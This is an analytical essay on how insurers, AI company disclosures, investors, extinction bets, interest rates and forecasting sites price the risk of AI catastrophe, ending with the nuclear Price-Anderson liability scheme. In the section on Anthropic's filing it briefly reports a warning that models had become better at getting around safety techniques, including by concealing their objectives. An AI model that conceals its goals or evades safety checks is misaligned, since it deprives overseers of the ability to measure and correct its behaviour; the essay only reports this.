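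Actually using an exclusion is better evidence, because the insurer can lose customers by doing so. In October 2026 the head of insurance broking at Marsh, the largest broker, told leading insurers that he would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposed AI exclusions. The most informative figure would be the difference in premium between two policies identical except for the exclusion. A discount of 1% would suggest that the insurer expects few AI claims, or none that it would have to pay, while a discount of 30% would suggest that it expects to pay a lot in AI claims. As with any premium, part of the difference would be loading.

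### Cyber insurance as a precedent

Insurers went through something similar with computer crime. They sold the first narrow cyber policies in the late 1990s, and over the next two decades ISO introduced clauses that removed data and cyber losses from standard liability cover. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, Lloyd's required property policies to state by 2020 whether they covered cyber losses. Meanwhile, the market for separate cyber cover grew. Munich Re estimated it at nearly $15 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Reuters.

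Cyber risk proved insurable despite insurers' exclusions, which is a good reason not to conclude that AI risk is uninsurable. The cyber exclusions fit better with insurers not knowing enough about the risk, since cover expanded after a series of large breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave them claims to study. They also fit a commercial motive, because excluding a risk from one policy creates demand for another. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) observes that insurers are again introducing exclusions while marketing separate AI policies.

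A large insurance market does not necessarily judge risk accurately. CSIS cites a 2025 study in which the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. Showing whether the insurers' estimates were good would require comparing premiums with claims over many years.

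Businesses that lost cyber cover from their liability policies could already buy it separately, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent product from state-licensed insurers for contractors who lose AI cover. Cyber failures can hit many companies at once, as NotPetya did, and as a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike did in 2024. CSIS cites the CrowdStrike case, but it draws too sharp a contrast when it says that a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others, while a fault in a shared AI model would.

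### Who is a neutral judge?

An insurer can exclude AI instead of estimating its risks well. Once it has done so, it loses nothing except some customers if its opinion of AI is wrong in either direction. So although insurers have no product to defend in arguments about AI safety, their exclusions don't show that they have judged the risks accurately.

Most insurers have not yet excluded AI, so they are exposed to risks they have not estimated or priced. According to Hindustan Times, Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in "silent" policies, which neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Large claims would lead insurers to estimate these risks, and would be much better evidence about them than the exclusions are.

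Specialist sellers of AI cover have thought about the risk, but they earn more if customers are worried. The head of Testudo, one such start-up, said that the amount of cover the biggest AI companies want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He is probably right, and his firm benefits when people hear it. The best-known statistic is that American lawsuits over AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Insurance Journal credits it to the broker Gallagher, but CSIS traces the data to Testudo. The figure may be accurate, but it starts from a year before ChatGPT existed, when there were few such lawsuits.

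Many of these sellers do not bear the losses either. Leung and colleagues note that managing general agents, including Armilla, AIUC, Testudo and Vouch, dominate the market. A managing general agent designs, prices and sells policies, while an insurer, often a Lloyd's syndicate, pays the claims. These agents usually earn commission, sometimes with a share of the profit, so they can do well for several years on policies that are too cheap. The condition that judges pay for their own errors is therefore only weakly met. The insurer has a reason to check its agent's prices, but it may not check them very carefully for a small line of business.

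Academic work is not entirely separate from the industry. Eling co-wrote the Geneva Association's report on the same subject, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, title page), with a director of the association. Its survey of 600 firms found that more than 90% felt they needed AI cover and that over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it, which is welcome news to insurers. But firms can say so in a survey without committing to buy anything, and Eling's advice to sell narrow cover with low limits does not read like promotion.

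Of the insurers, Munich Re comes closest to being a judge of AI with its own money at stake. It tests the models it insures, pays the claims itself and has eight years' experience. Its prices would be worth studying if it published them with its claims data, but they would reflect only the risk of errors by particular models at particular firms, and only the first $50 million of loss.

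## How much AI companies and their shareholders stand to lose

An insurer can exclude AI from its policies, but a company that builds AI models remains exposed to losses from its own accidents, because victims can sue and customers can leave. Outsiders can best measure this exposure at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it had to publish its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

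### From a copyright settlement to a catastrophe

On 26 October, Anthropic filed the registration statement that American law requires before a public share sale. According to the newsletter thezvi, the company had $112.4 billion of cash and $19.3 billion of short-term investments at the end of June, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) cites an amendment of 2 November for its figures of about $895.4 billion in total purchase and lease commitments, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. With the proceeds of the share sale and of a private placement with six technology companies, Anthropic would have about $250 billion in hand, before fees and whatever it has spent since September.

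Anthropic can easily afford a loss of ordinary size. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given indemnities, which are promises to reimburse someone else's losses, with no upper limit. For losses of this kind, a developer faces much the same risk as a motor insurer. If it underestimates how often its models make expensive mistakes, it pays for them, and if it overestimates, it spends too much on precautions and loses sales to rivals.

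Suppose criminals use a model to shut down banks and hospitals in several countries, causing $100 billion in damage. If the victims won in court, Anthropic could pay them and still have enough cash for about two years of computing bills at the current rate. A $500 billion disaster would force it to ask investors for more money when they would be least willing to provide it.

Limited liability stops the loss at some point. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares but nothing more, so victims who have exhausted the company's assets generally cannot pursue its owners for the rest, as policyholders could pursue the Names at Lloyd's. On 3 December, Anthropic's market value was about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The table assumes that victims win full compensation and that the company could turn its entire market value into cash:

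| Harm | Most the company could pay | Least that others would bear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | Nothing |
| $10 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $8.4 trillion |

The most an AI company could pay victims is much less than its market value, because that value depends on future profits that a disaster would largely destroy. Suppliers and lenders would also compete with the victims for whatever was left.

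Shareholders can lose money even if the company pays no compensation. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and regulation that hurt its own business. This gives AI companies a shared interest in avoiding disasters, but it also weakens the link between a company's losses and its own risk estimates, because even a careful company can lose heavily from a rival's mistake.

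### What shareholders gain by going ahead

Suppose a new model would add $50 billion to a developer's value if nothing went wrong, and has a chance p of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe that wipes out the whole $1.6 trillion company. Releasing it benefits the shareholders on average if:

(1 − p) × $50 billion > p × $1.6 trillion

Shareholders expect to gain from releasing the model whenever p, the chance of a catastrophe, is below about 3%. So they have no financial reason to find out whether the chance is 1% or 2%, because they would release the model either way. If they had to pay for the whole catastrophe, p would have to be below about 0.5%. The 3% threshold would be the same if the harm were $100 trillion, because their loss is capped, as it was for AIG's shareholders.

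People can also believe that AI is very dangerous and still invest in it. If someone puts $10,000 into an AI developer and sees a 20% chance of losing it all in a catastrophe and an 80% chance of doubling it, they can expect to have $16,000 on average. With the same potential gain, the investment makes sense at any chance of catastrophe below 50%. Extinction would not affect the choice between Anthropic's shares and its bonds, as thezvi points out, because both would do equally badly.

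Founders and staff have a similar bet with more of their wealth in it. Anthropic's seven founders agreed to restrictions on selling that last up to a year, so a large part of their wealth will remain exposed for at least that long. Others have started to sell. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* reports that Krishna Rao, the finance chief, sold 29% of his holding for about $75 million on 27 November. People sell shares to pay tax or spread their risk, so the sale is weak evidence of his beliefs. But a later disaster at Anthropic would not reduce that $75 million, just as the collapse of Bear Stearns did not reduce what its executives had already taken out.

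Some employees have pledged shares to charity and receive special voting shares largely in proportion to their pledges. They have given up part of their personal gain but probably still want the pledged shares to be worth a lot.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic wrote in its registration statement that advanced AI, without enough safeguards and oversight, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk would be greatest if people misused such systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also acknowledged this concern among its own people (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their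 objectives, so it might become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

Anthropic wrote that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review also quotes Anthropic's warning that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. These statements from a would-be customer support what insurers and brokers say about the lack of cover. But, like an insurer's refusal to offer cover, they are almost no evidence of how likely such a loss is.

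These warnings contain no probabilities, so nobody could check them for calibration. The law also gives companies little reason to weigh the risks they list. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company, its directors and the banks that sell its shares if the registration statement omits an important fact. A company that lists a danger that never arrives faces no comparable penalty, so the condition of two-sided cost is not met. If a company's lawyers see a one-in-1,000 chance that omitting a warning will lead to a $10 billion judgment, the omission has an expected cost of $10 million. Including the warning costs almost nothing, so they include it even if they think the danger is remote.

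The law is stricter about what companies say about past events than about what they predict. American courts have let investors sue companies that described a problem as merely possible when it had already happened. A registration statement is therefore better evidence of known incidents than of future dangers.

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, which also develops AI and sold shares in June. Anthropic may see more danger, or it may have more cautious lawyers. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone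 else, and calls for a second prospectus. The company said little about those risks because the filing is meant to tell buyers what might reduce the value of their shares.

Anthropic also had a reason to sound less alarmed. thezvi thinks the company downplayed the danger considerably, mentioning existential risk only briefly, because it wanted to seem as much like a normal business as possible. Lawyers add risks and salespeople soften them, so an outsider cannot tell whether the final text overstates or understates what the company believes.

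The warnings did not prevent the sale. Orders were reportedly about six times the available shares, and Anthropic priced them at $83, above its range of $70 to $78. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and that trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November. The shares closed that day at $97.17, fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 eight days later. Nobody knows what they would have sold for without the warnings, and a price that can rise 65% in eight days is too volatile for anyone to infer from it whether buyers put the chance of a ruinous accident at 1% or 3%.

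OpenAI has made no comparable public statement. It filed draft documents with the regulator confidentially (International Bar Association, *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*), and in September it ruled out going public in 2026, citing safety (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). Ryan reports that the company is now preparing to go public in 2027 (*OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

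### Leaders who say the danger is high

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been far more specific in public than his company was in its filing. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. An essay on the news site Common Dreams quotes him as putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which could include outcomes short of extinction. A forecast of such a loosely defined event would be hard to score.

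Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%. He was responding to a colleague who had resigned in September and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives".

An AI company can benefit from warning that AI is dangerous. Critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as promoting its products as so good that they are bad. A model that could bring down a power grid can presumably also write a firm's software. Anthropic also courts business customers by emphasizing safety. The newsletter The State of AI called existential risk an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic to discuss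 before the company had to put its views in a signed filing.

But the statements can also hurt the companies. Several advocacy organizations are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm, and a chief executive's published estimate could help show what he knew. An admission of danger from someone who profits from seeming safe deserves more weight than a reassurance would, as the superintendent's reports on worn-out rails did in Putnam's case.

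The order of events also suggests that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were sincere about the dangers of AI. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recall that the founders feared that firms such as Google would develop AI unsafely. They had this fear before they had any shares in either company to promote. Schneier and Sanders argue that the market's incentives then co-opted both companies.

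Anthropic has sometimes lost business over its principles. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was not about extinction. thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it will lose to rivals if its models do not speed up its own research. A person who puts the danger at 20% could still act this way if he believed that others would build the same systems without him.

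Amodei and Hubinger probably mean what they say, but their estimates may still be inaccurate. Neither would lose money specifically because the right figure was 2% or 60%, and the bankers who bought houses in 2006 were also sincere but wrong. Taleb and Sandis advise looking at a forecaster's portfolio, but that does not help much here, because a fortune in AI shares is consistent with almost any estimate below 50% if the shares would double in a good outcome.

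### Personal danger as a stake

Founders also stand to lose their own lives if an AI kills everyone, and no limited liability law protects them from that. This may well make them more careful. But unlike an insurer's loss, the size of theirs does not depend on whether they estimated the risk correctly.

Suppose one founder puts the chance of extinction at 1%, a rival puts it at 20%, and the rival is right. If extinction happens, both die, so the rival gains nothing from the better estimate. In insurance, a company that estimates fire risk more accurately takes customers from its less accurate competitors. Extinction can't favor better judges in this way, because it kills them along with everyone else.

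A founder also controls only part of the danger, unlike Hammurabi's builder, who answered only for his own houses. Say a founder believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that his own company accounts for two of those ten percentage points. Closing it would reduce his risk of being killed by AI from 10% to 8%, or by less if his staff joined a rival, and would cost him most of his fortune. The company adds the same two points to the risk for about eight billion other people, but he has no selfish reason to count their deaths.

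Fear may even make the estimate worse, as the threat of an electric shock did in experiments by Engelmann and colleagues. Someone who dreads an outcome and stands to become very rich if it does not happen has two reasons to hope it is unlikely.

### Should the share sale have waited?

The essay on Common Dreams, published before the sale, argued that Congress should postpone it. Its author regards limited liability as a privilege that the state grants on the assumption that companies' harms are insured, regulated or otherwise compensated. A chemical plant's insurance and capital can pay for an explosion, but no fund can compensate for an existential catastrophe. The author therefore wanted a moratorium on share sales by leading AI developers until a law required a federal licence, independent testing, and insurance and compensation funds proportionate to plausible harm.

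The author also feared that a share sale would make later restraint harder. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, so a pause would leave it paying for capacity it had planned to use for training. Once pension funds held the shares, millions of households would lose money from a slowdown. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates such sales, can delay an offering but cannot block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous. Only Congress could do that, and the author notes that Congress has required approval for securities issued by railroads and electric utilities.

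One reply is that less careful companies, or China, would race ahead. The essay answers that governments solve such problems with enforceable agreements, and that inspection would be easier because only a few factories make the most advanced chips. But it notes that the United States has not offered China a verifiable agreement, so a moratorium meant to last "a few months" could easily have become much longer.

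Amodei gave a different reply on the day of the listing. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and said the money strengthened the company's resolve. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders cannot easily force him to break this promise. The arrangement also prevents outsiders from forcing him to keep it, and the company must pay its computing bills regardless of who controls the votes.

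Postponing the public offering would not have made Anthropic's owners liable for more of the harm. They already had limited liability as private investors, and the company had raised $141.1 billion before it went public. The sale gave Anthropic more money from which victims might collect, and the filing made its risk disclosures public, which OpenAI has not yet had to do. The strongest argument for waiting is that the sale gave many more people an interest in AI development continuing, without changing who would bear the harm from a catastrophe.

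## Bets and prices on a catastrophe nobody could collect on

An investor can own AI shares while thinking extinction very likely or almost impossible, and the price of a bet on extinction itself wouldn't reveal what traders believe either. Suppose a trading site offers a contract that pays $1 million if AI kills everyone before 2040. A buyer who turns out to be right will be dead, so the contract is worth nothing to them whether the chance is 1% or 50%. The seller will never have to pay, so the contract's price would be close to zero in either case.

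The prices of ordinary contracts leave extinction out too. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, start from the standard formula for the price of an asset:

price today = average over all possible futures of (payout × value of a dollar in that future)

Suppose investors put no value on payouts after human extinction. They see a 20% chance of extinction before 2040, and a 30% chance that, if humanity survives, someone will have walked on Mars by then. Ignoring interest, a promise of $1 in 2040 is worth 80 cents today, and a contract that pays $1 in 2040 for a Mars landing is worth 24 cents. If investors saw no risk of extinction, the prices would be $1 and 30 cents. The second price is 30% of the first in both cases, so comparing two contracts that pay on the same date cannot measure the risk. An outsider has to compare the value of money now with the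 value of money later.

### Catastrophes with survivors

A contract on a smaller catastrophe can pay out normally. If an AI caused $100 billion of damage by hacking, banks and courts would survive, and a winner could collect much as an insurer collects from a catastrophe bond. But a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might destroy the trading site, the currency or the courts that enforce debts. Collateral would help only if somebody could still deliver it and it still had value.

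Suppose the true chance of such a disaster is 5%, and buyers think a winner would have a 40% chance of getting paid. A contract that pays $1 is then worth 2 cents, and an outsider who took the price as a probability would put the danger at less than half its true level. But survivors might be poor, and if a dollar were worth three times as much to them as it is to buyers now, the contract would be worth 6 cents. An outsider who knows neither the chance of payment nor how much survivors would value the money cannot tell whether the price understates or overstates the danger.

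### Paying the pessimist first

Bettors can get round the problem by reversing the order of payment. The optimist pays now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives. Suppose the pessimist receives $100 and must repay $125 in ten years. With no ordinary interest, the pessimist breaks even when:

(1 − p) × $125 = $100

This makes p, the chance of extinction, 20%. Accounting for ordinary interest lowers this figure greatly. If $100 could earn 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, it would grow to about $122 in ten years, and repaying $125 would break even if the chance of extinction were only 2.5%.

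Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, though he would almost certainly be unable to collect. If either man dies, his heirs take over his side, but Yudkowsky's main heir owes nothing unless they inherited more than $200 from him.

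Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of extinction is 50%. If he could have borrowed at 1% above inflation, he breaks even at 43%. Neither figure is a good estimate of what he believed. He said the bet was not necessarily a strong statement of his views. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, and he joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's winning streak to save the world.

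Caplan called it mainly a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. He also had to trust Yudkowsky to remember the debt and be able to pay it. If he saw a 10% chance of getting nothing, his expected return fell to about 4.6% a year. Both men got publicity, and Caplan, who is proud of his betting record, presumably enjoyed the prospect of another win. Like the one ducat that Kant's confident man would bet, the stake was also small enough that neither had to think very hard about it.

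Caplan's side of the bet is even weaker evidence about the danger than Yudkowsky's. If he would otherwise have put the $100 in a government bond, extinction would make the bond as worthless as Yudkowsky's promise. So the bet is the better investment if Yudkowsky has promised more than the bond would pay, however likely extinction is. The chance of extinction matters to his choice only if he would otherwise have spent the money.

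Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn accepted $250, agreeing to repay $500 plus inflation if the world survives to 1 January 2030. Repayment would double Caplan's money in under four years, a return of at least 19% a year. That is far above any ordinary interest rate, so the bet is better evidence that Colbourn is afraid than one at an ordinary rate would be. Colbourn has also taken a larger bet, in which his opponent paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports. He was willing to bet up to $250,000 but found it hard to guarantee repayment.

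Caplan adds that he has never met anyone afraid of AI who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, as he thinks they would if their fear were sincere. This is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of doom. But someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 30% expects a 70% chance of having to repay, and may prefer to spend their money on preventing the disaster.

According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, people who fear AI usually give one of two answers when asked why they don't trade on their fear. Some say they did, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Others say that markets cannot price an event nobody can foresee. Buying Nvidia shares shows only that they expected demand for AI to grow, which many people who don't fear AI also expected.

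### Why fear should raise interest rates

In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. If it doesn't, the enormous market in ordinary loans may already reflect what investors think about extinction.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to bring either extinction or riches. People who expect to die soon or to be far richer have little reason to save, and if many people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest. Because investors can buy bonds that run for 30 years or more, rates should rise long before the AI arrives. In the blog post that preceded the paper, they observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, and concluded that either such AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly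 wrong.

The simplest version of the theory is:

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ measures how readily they shift spending between years when interest rates change. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy, gives 31%.

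A risk of extinction raises ρ, and the effect is much smaller. If all investors believed in the same constant risk, the rate would rise by about as much as the yearly chance:

| Chance of extinction each year | Rise in real interest rate | Chance of extinction within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 3% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 points | 14% |
| 1% | 1 point | 26% |
| 3% | 3 points | 60% |

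In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He said markets were not forecasting 30% growth any time soon, though 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. A risk of extinction is also hard to detect this way. Long-term rates had risen three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, which Halperin thought was probably because central banks were fighting inflation. A one-point rise could easily go unnoticed among such changes, even though it could mean investors saw a one-in-four chance of extinction within 30 years.

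### Evidence and objections

Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using professional forecasts for 89 countries. When forecasters raised a country's expected growth by one point, its real interest rate rose by about half a point on average. At that rate, 30% growth would still add about 15 points. But growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates. The test also left out cases where forecasters changed their growth estimate by more than half a point between surveys, so applying its result to 30% growth extrapolates far beyond the data.

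The evidence about death comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study there, people who learned that they had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the claim that people who expect to die sooner save less, but they cannot show what happens to interest rates when everyone fears death at once.

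Workers who think AI may take their jobs, however, have a reason to save more, even if the average person will be richer. Chow and colleagues accept that rates could fall if AI made future incomes uncertain enough. They also say growth would not change rates if people cared only about how much they consume compared with others, or if new products kept an extra dollar as valuable as before. Neither case weakens the argument about extinction.

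Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", since it matters, for example, who receives it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may expect to be poorer, so they save more. Interest rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to hopes or fears about the future. Halperin notes that AI companies are borrowing heavily for data centres, which is probably already pushing rates up.

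The argument also assumes that traders who disagree with the market will correct it. A trader who expects extinction can sell 30-year bonds short, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. If the real rate rose from 2.75% to 3.75%, a bond that pays everything at the end would lose about a quarter of its price, and the trader would keep the difference. But the trader profits only if other investors become afraid while everyone is still alive. Otherwise, the trader loses money every year until extinction. Someone who correctly expects rapid growth will be alive to profit when rates rise, so competition should correct rates that ignore growth much better than rates that ignore extinction.

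### Bond yields when new models appear

Andrews and Farboodi examined how interest rates moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. The simple theory predicts that yields, the interest rates that bonds pay at their market price, would rise if new models made investors expect riches or extinction sooner. Instead, yields on long-term American government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

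The fall in yields could be partly luck. If releases were spread randomly over each year, changes this large would appear about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time in a window of 30 days on either side. The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases around which forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their expected date for general AI. Yields changed little around the other 13.

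In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 percentage points, or else it lowered expected growth. If the chance fell, thirty releases would have lowered it by 2.93 points, so it must have been at least 2.93% a year before ChatGPT came out. That amounts to a 59% chance within 30 years, and it is hard to believe that bond investors expected this. Andrews and Farboodi also find their estimates surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

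They compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones that mature on the same date. As with the Mars contract, the ratio of the two prices should stay the same if only the chance of extinction or limitless abundance has changed. The ratio changed for longer bonds, so at least part of the movement had another cause. AI might, for instance, have enriched people who save a large share of their wealth, or made government debt look safer. The second possibility fits less well, because the cost of insuring against an American default changed little.

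*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended the test to 47 models, including 23 open models, which anyone can download. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about 0.1 points around the release of open ones. Across all releases, the change was roughly zero. Metaculus forecasters moved their dates for general AI similarly after both kinds of release, so fear of advanced AI cannot easily explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect open and closed models to benefit different people. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date forward and those that pushed it back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result.

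### Contracts that take ten years to settle

Even when a winner would be alive to collect, a price can be inaccurate because the payout is too far away. Suppose a trader knows that an event has a 5% chance and can earn 4% a year from government bonds. A trading site sells "yes" and "no" contracts that pay $1, and it charges no fees but pays no interest on the money traders put in. The trader will buy only if the contract should earn more than the bonds:

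| Time until the contract pays | Buys "yes" if it costs less than | Buys "no" if "yes" costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 5.0 cents | 5.3 cents |
| One year | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents |
| Ten years | 3.4 cents | 35.8 cents |

If traders had to wait ten years for a payout, enthusiasts could hold the price at 20 cents, four times the true chance, and a trader would have no reason to correct it. The trader might still buy "no" hoping to sell it at a profit next year, but that profit would depend on other traders changing their minds by then. A site that paid 4% interest on stakes would solve most of this problem, though traders would still have to trust it to stay in business for ten years.

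The evidence on real contracts fits this reasoning. On InTrade the favourite-longshot bias faded as settlement approached, and Kalshi's prices also became more accurate. But Kalshi was less than five years old when Bürgi and colleagues' data ended, so no ten-year contract could have settled there, and the error in one could be much larger.

Private bets can run for longer because the two sides need not deposit money with anyone, but then they have to trust each other. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet between Caplan and Karnofsky that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky, who expects AI to change the world economy dramatically for better or worse, wins $5,000 if Caplan, the other party to the bet, judges that at least one of a list of extreme outcomes plausibly came true in some year.

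### Unpaid forecasts

Metaculus avoids the problem of tied-up money because its forecasters stake none. Andrews and Farboodi counted the forecasters on several of its AI questions in June 2026. More than 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would appear, and even more had forecast whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. The site's combined forecast for the 2040 question has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023. Fewer people had forecast what would happen next. On the time it would take to get from a weak form of general AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, there were 344 forecasters, and 144 had forecast when world output would first grow by 30% in a year.

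A forecaster on such a site competes for a good score instead of money, and extinction spoils scores as well. Take someone who believes that the chance of extinction before 2040 is q but states p. Under the Brier score, the penalty is p² if humanity survives. If it does not, nobody is left to record the penalty. The expected penalty that anyone will ever count is:

(1 − q) × p²

A forecast of extinction can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, so someone who thinks the chance is 20% gets the best possible score by stating 0%. Forecasters may answer honestly anyway because they want to warn others or dislike lying. But honesty doesn't improve their scores, so a low forecast of extinction from people who compete for scores is very weak evidence that they think the danger is small.

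## Proposals to make someone pay for AI catastrophe risk

Nobody can collect on a bet about extinction, so a forecaster who understates the risk loses nothing. But a government can make companies pay towards the cost of a catastrophe before it happens, or pay heavily for smaller disasters whose survivors can claim compensation. American law already has ways to collect money for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and most proposals for AI copy one of the two.

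### How the nuclear industry pays

Insurers would not cover the first commercial reactors, and most utilities would not build them without cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve both problems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release they give up most of their legal defences. In return, the act limits what they pay:

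| Who pays | When | Up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurers | First | $500 million per site |
| Owners of all 95 covered reactors | Once damage passes $500 million | $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in all |
| The same owners | If that is not enough | 5% more, about $0.75 billion in all |
| Whoever Congress chooses | Beyond about $16.3 billion | No fixed sum |

American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, but unlike the exclusions for AI, these come with replacement coverage. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, is the only seller of the first layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium in 2025 as about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. Reactor owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million a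 year per reactor, so the full sum would take almost seven years to arrive. No accident has ever used up the first layer. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost about $71 million.

Every owner pays the same amount per reactor towards the second layer, whichever reactor failed. After a $100 billion accident, careless and careful owners alike would pay about $166 million per reactor. The careless owner would also lose its plant, which is probably a stronger reason to take care. But sharing the payment gives the other owners a reason to watch it. In 1979, after Three Mile Island, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include engineers from other plants to inspect each plant.

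*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports that American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, also inspects plants, and adds a surcharge to the premiums of those that do badly. The insurer's ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's reports and with the institute's confidential safety index. This suggests that insurers can tell safer plants from less safe ones, though they may be learning this partly from the regulator.

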